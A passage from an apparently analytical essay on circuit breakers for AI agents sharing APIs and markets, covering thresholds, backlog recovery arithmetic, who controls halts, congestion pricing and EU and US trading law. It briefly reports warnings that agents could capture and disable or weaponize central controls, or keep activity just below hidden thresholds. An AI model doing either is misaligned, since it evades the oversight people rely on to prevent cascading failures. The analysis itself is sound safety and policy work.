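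Reid et al. and Tomašev et al. both favor hidden triggers, because agents might otherwise keep their activity just below the threshold. This argument is convincing for fraud, where an agent that stays just below the limit is still cheating. It is weaker for overload, because a published load limit is meant to make agents slow down enough to stay below it.

Hidden thresholds also have drawbacks. Owners cannot prepare for a halt they can't foresee, and they cannot check whether the operator treats them equally. Agents may also work out the threshold after a few halts. For overload, publishing the limit and removing the reward for rushing is probably better. For example, the provider could assign places by lottery or take back places from idle sessions. If it takes back idle places, it would have to allow for slow tools so that agents waiting for a search result don't lose theirs.

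Staggered thresholds avoid stopping all agents at once, as with the spaced selling limits described earlier. A provider might pause overnight jobs at 80% of capacity, ordinary sessions at 90% and critical work only as a last resort. Staggering thresholds between providers is riskier, because when one provider halts first, the agents using it can move to the others and overload them. A provider that halts early therefore needs a way to make agents wait instead of switching.

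### Reopening without a second overload

Suppose three firms each send 30 requests per second to an API that can answer 100 per second. The API can handle their combined load of 90. A 60-second halt defers 90 × 60 = 5,400 requests. Each firm's software gives up on a request after ten seconds and sends it again.

If the firms release all the deferred requests at once, the API answers 1,000 of them in the first ten seconds. The other 4,400 time out, and the firms send them again. Another 900 new requests have arrived in the meantime, so the queue now contains

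5,400 − 1,000 + 4,400 + 900 = 9,700 requests.

A new request has to wait about 97 seconds, and its sender will give up long before then. Unless the API discards abandoned requests, the halt has caused a retry storm.

If the firms instead keep the deferred requests on their own computers and together release ten per second on top of normal traffic, the API receives exactly the 100 per second it can answer. The backlog clears in 5,400 ÷ 10 = 540 seconds, or nine minutes. In general,

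recovery time = length of halt × normal load ÷ spare capacity.

| Normal load on an API that answers 100 requests per second | Time to clear the backlog from a one-minute halt |
|---|---|
| 50 per second | 1 minute |
| 80 per second | 4 minutes |
| 90 per second | 9 minutes |
| 95 per second | 19 minutes |

These are the shortest possible times, because they assume all the spare capacity is used, which leaves no room for random bursts. Releasing only five extra requests per second would take 18 minutes but leave a margin of 5%.

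With several owners, the plan fails if even one of them ignores it. Suppose two firms follow the schedule and the third releases its 1,800 deferred requests at once. All three firms' new requests then wait about 18 seconds and time out. Each firm also has a reason to release its requests first, because the API answers the earliest ones before they time out. The API can prevent this by giving each firm a separate queue and a third of the capacity, so that one firm's requests don't delay another's.

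*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes waiting for a diagnosis before resuming, but this can create a long backlog. By the same formula, if an investigation keeps this API closed for an hour and the firms cancel nothing, clearing the backlog takes another nine hours. However, reopening before anyone knows the cause risks a second failure. A compromise is to admit a small share of the traffic during the investigation and increase that share only while replies stay fast. Firms can also cancel requests they no longer need. If they cancel half of the 5,400, the backlog clears in four and a half minutes.

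### Who may trip the breaker

The speed of cascading failures is a reason to make circuit breakers automatic. The liquidations on Hyperliquid in October 2025 took about 11 minutes, which is little time for several companies to confer. A provider can safely automate small, reversible steps on its own servers, such as a temporary session cap. A mistaken halt across several providers does more damage, so one company's signal should not be enough to trigger it.

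Suppose three providers each run a monitor that detects 90% of real cascades and gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If a joint halt requires alarms from at least two monitors and their errors are independent, the providers will detect about 97% of cascades, and a false halt will occur on about one day in 3,400. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because the monitors watch similar agents that react to the same events, so their errors won't be independent.

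Whoever controls a circuit breaker may also misuse it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central controls and disable them or use them as a weapon. Attackers might not need to capture the controls if they can fake the signal that triggers them. For example, a group could open thousands of sessions to trip the breaker and shut out everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents that run on their own models, so either could spare its own product when it suspends others. Outside auditors could check the records of each halt for such favoritism, but only afterwards.

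### Who bears the cost

The firms that stop during a halt bear most of the burden, although everyone who uses the resource benefits. In the API example, one firm's burst might cause the halt, but all three would defer 1,800 requests.

Charging for congestion shifts more of the burden to whoever causes it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charges for agents that use a disproportionate share of computing power, and a very small tax on each interaction between agents. If every retry costs money, agents have a reason to send fewer, which lowers the loop gain. But many retries follow a fault at the provider, and it seems unfair to charge customers for an outage they didn't cause. A provider that earns more during shortages also has less reason to add capacity. Paying the proceeds to owners whose agents were suspended would avoid that problem and make owners more hesitant to call their work essential.

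But prices favor rich owners. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes an alternative in which every user receives the same amount of a special currency, which their agents use to bid for computing power or priority. Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may still bid more effectively.

Equal shares also require knowing who owns each agent. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. If each agent had an equal share of a scarce server, an owner with 88 agents would get 88 times as much as an owner with one. Shares therefore have to be assigned to verified owners, but in an open environment nobody can require owners to identify themselves.

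### What the law requires and leaves out

The law comes closest to requiring such breakers in automated trading, and its rules still apply when a language model chooses the trade. Besides the credit and capital limits mentioned earlier, the US market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates. In the European Union, the financial markets directive MiFID II requires algorithmic trading firms to set limits on their systems. Its detailed rules also require a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders. EU exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply.

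But most of these controls apply to one firm or customer at a time. A hundred firms can each stay within their limits while selling the same asset. A kill function cancels a firm's orders but leaves it with its existing holdings, which it may still have to sell. If several firms use kill functions at the same time, cancelling their bids can make a fall in prices worse.

Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to finance since January 2025. It lets European supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, inspect them and recommend changes. The first list, from November 2025, contained 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a supplier leaves serious risks unaddressed, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service.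 Using that power suddenly against a large supplier could itself move many agents to its competitors at once.

The act is about whether suppliers are reliable enough for finance. It doesn't set rules for how different customers' agents share a server, or for how competing AI providers would halt jointly or reopen in stages. When a coding agent's retries crowd out another company's requests, the main rules that apply are the provider's terms.

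Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt across many platforms. Customers might sue over the interruption, particularly if the alarm was false. Competition law could also be an obstacle, because an agreement between rival providers to refuse customers at the same time may look like an agreement to restrict supply.
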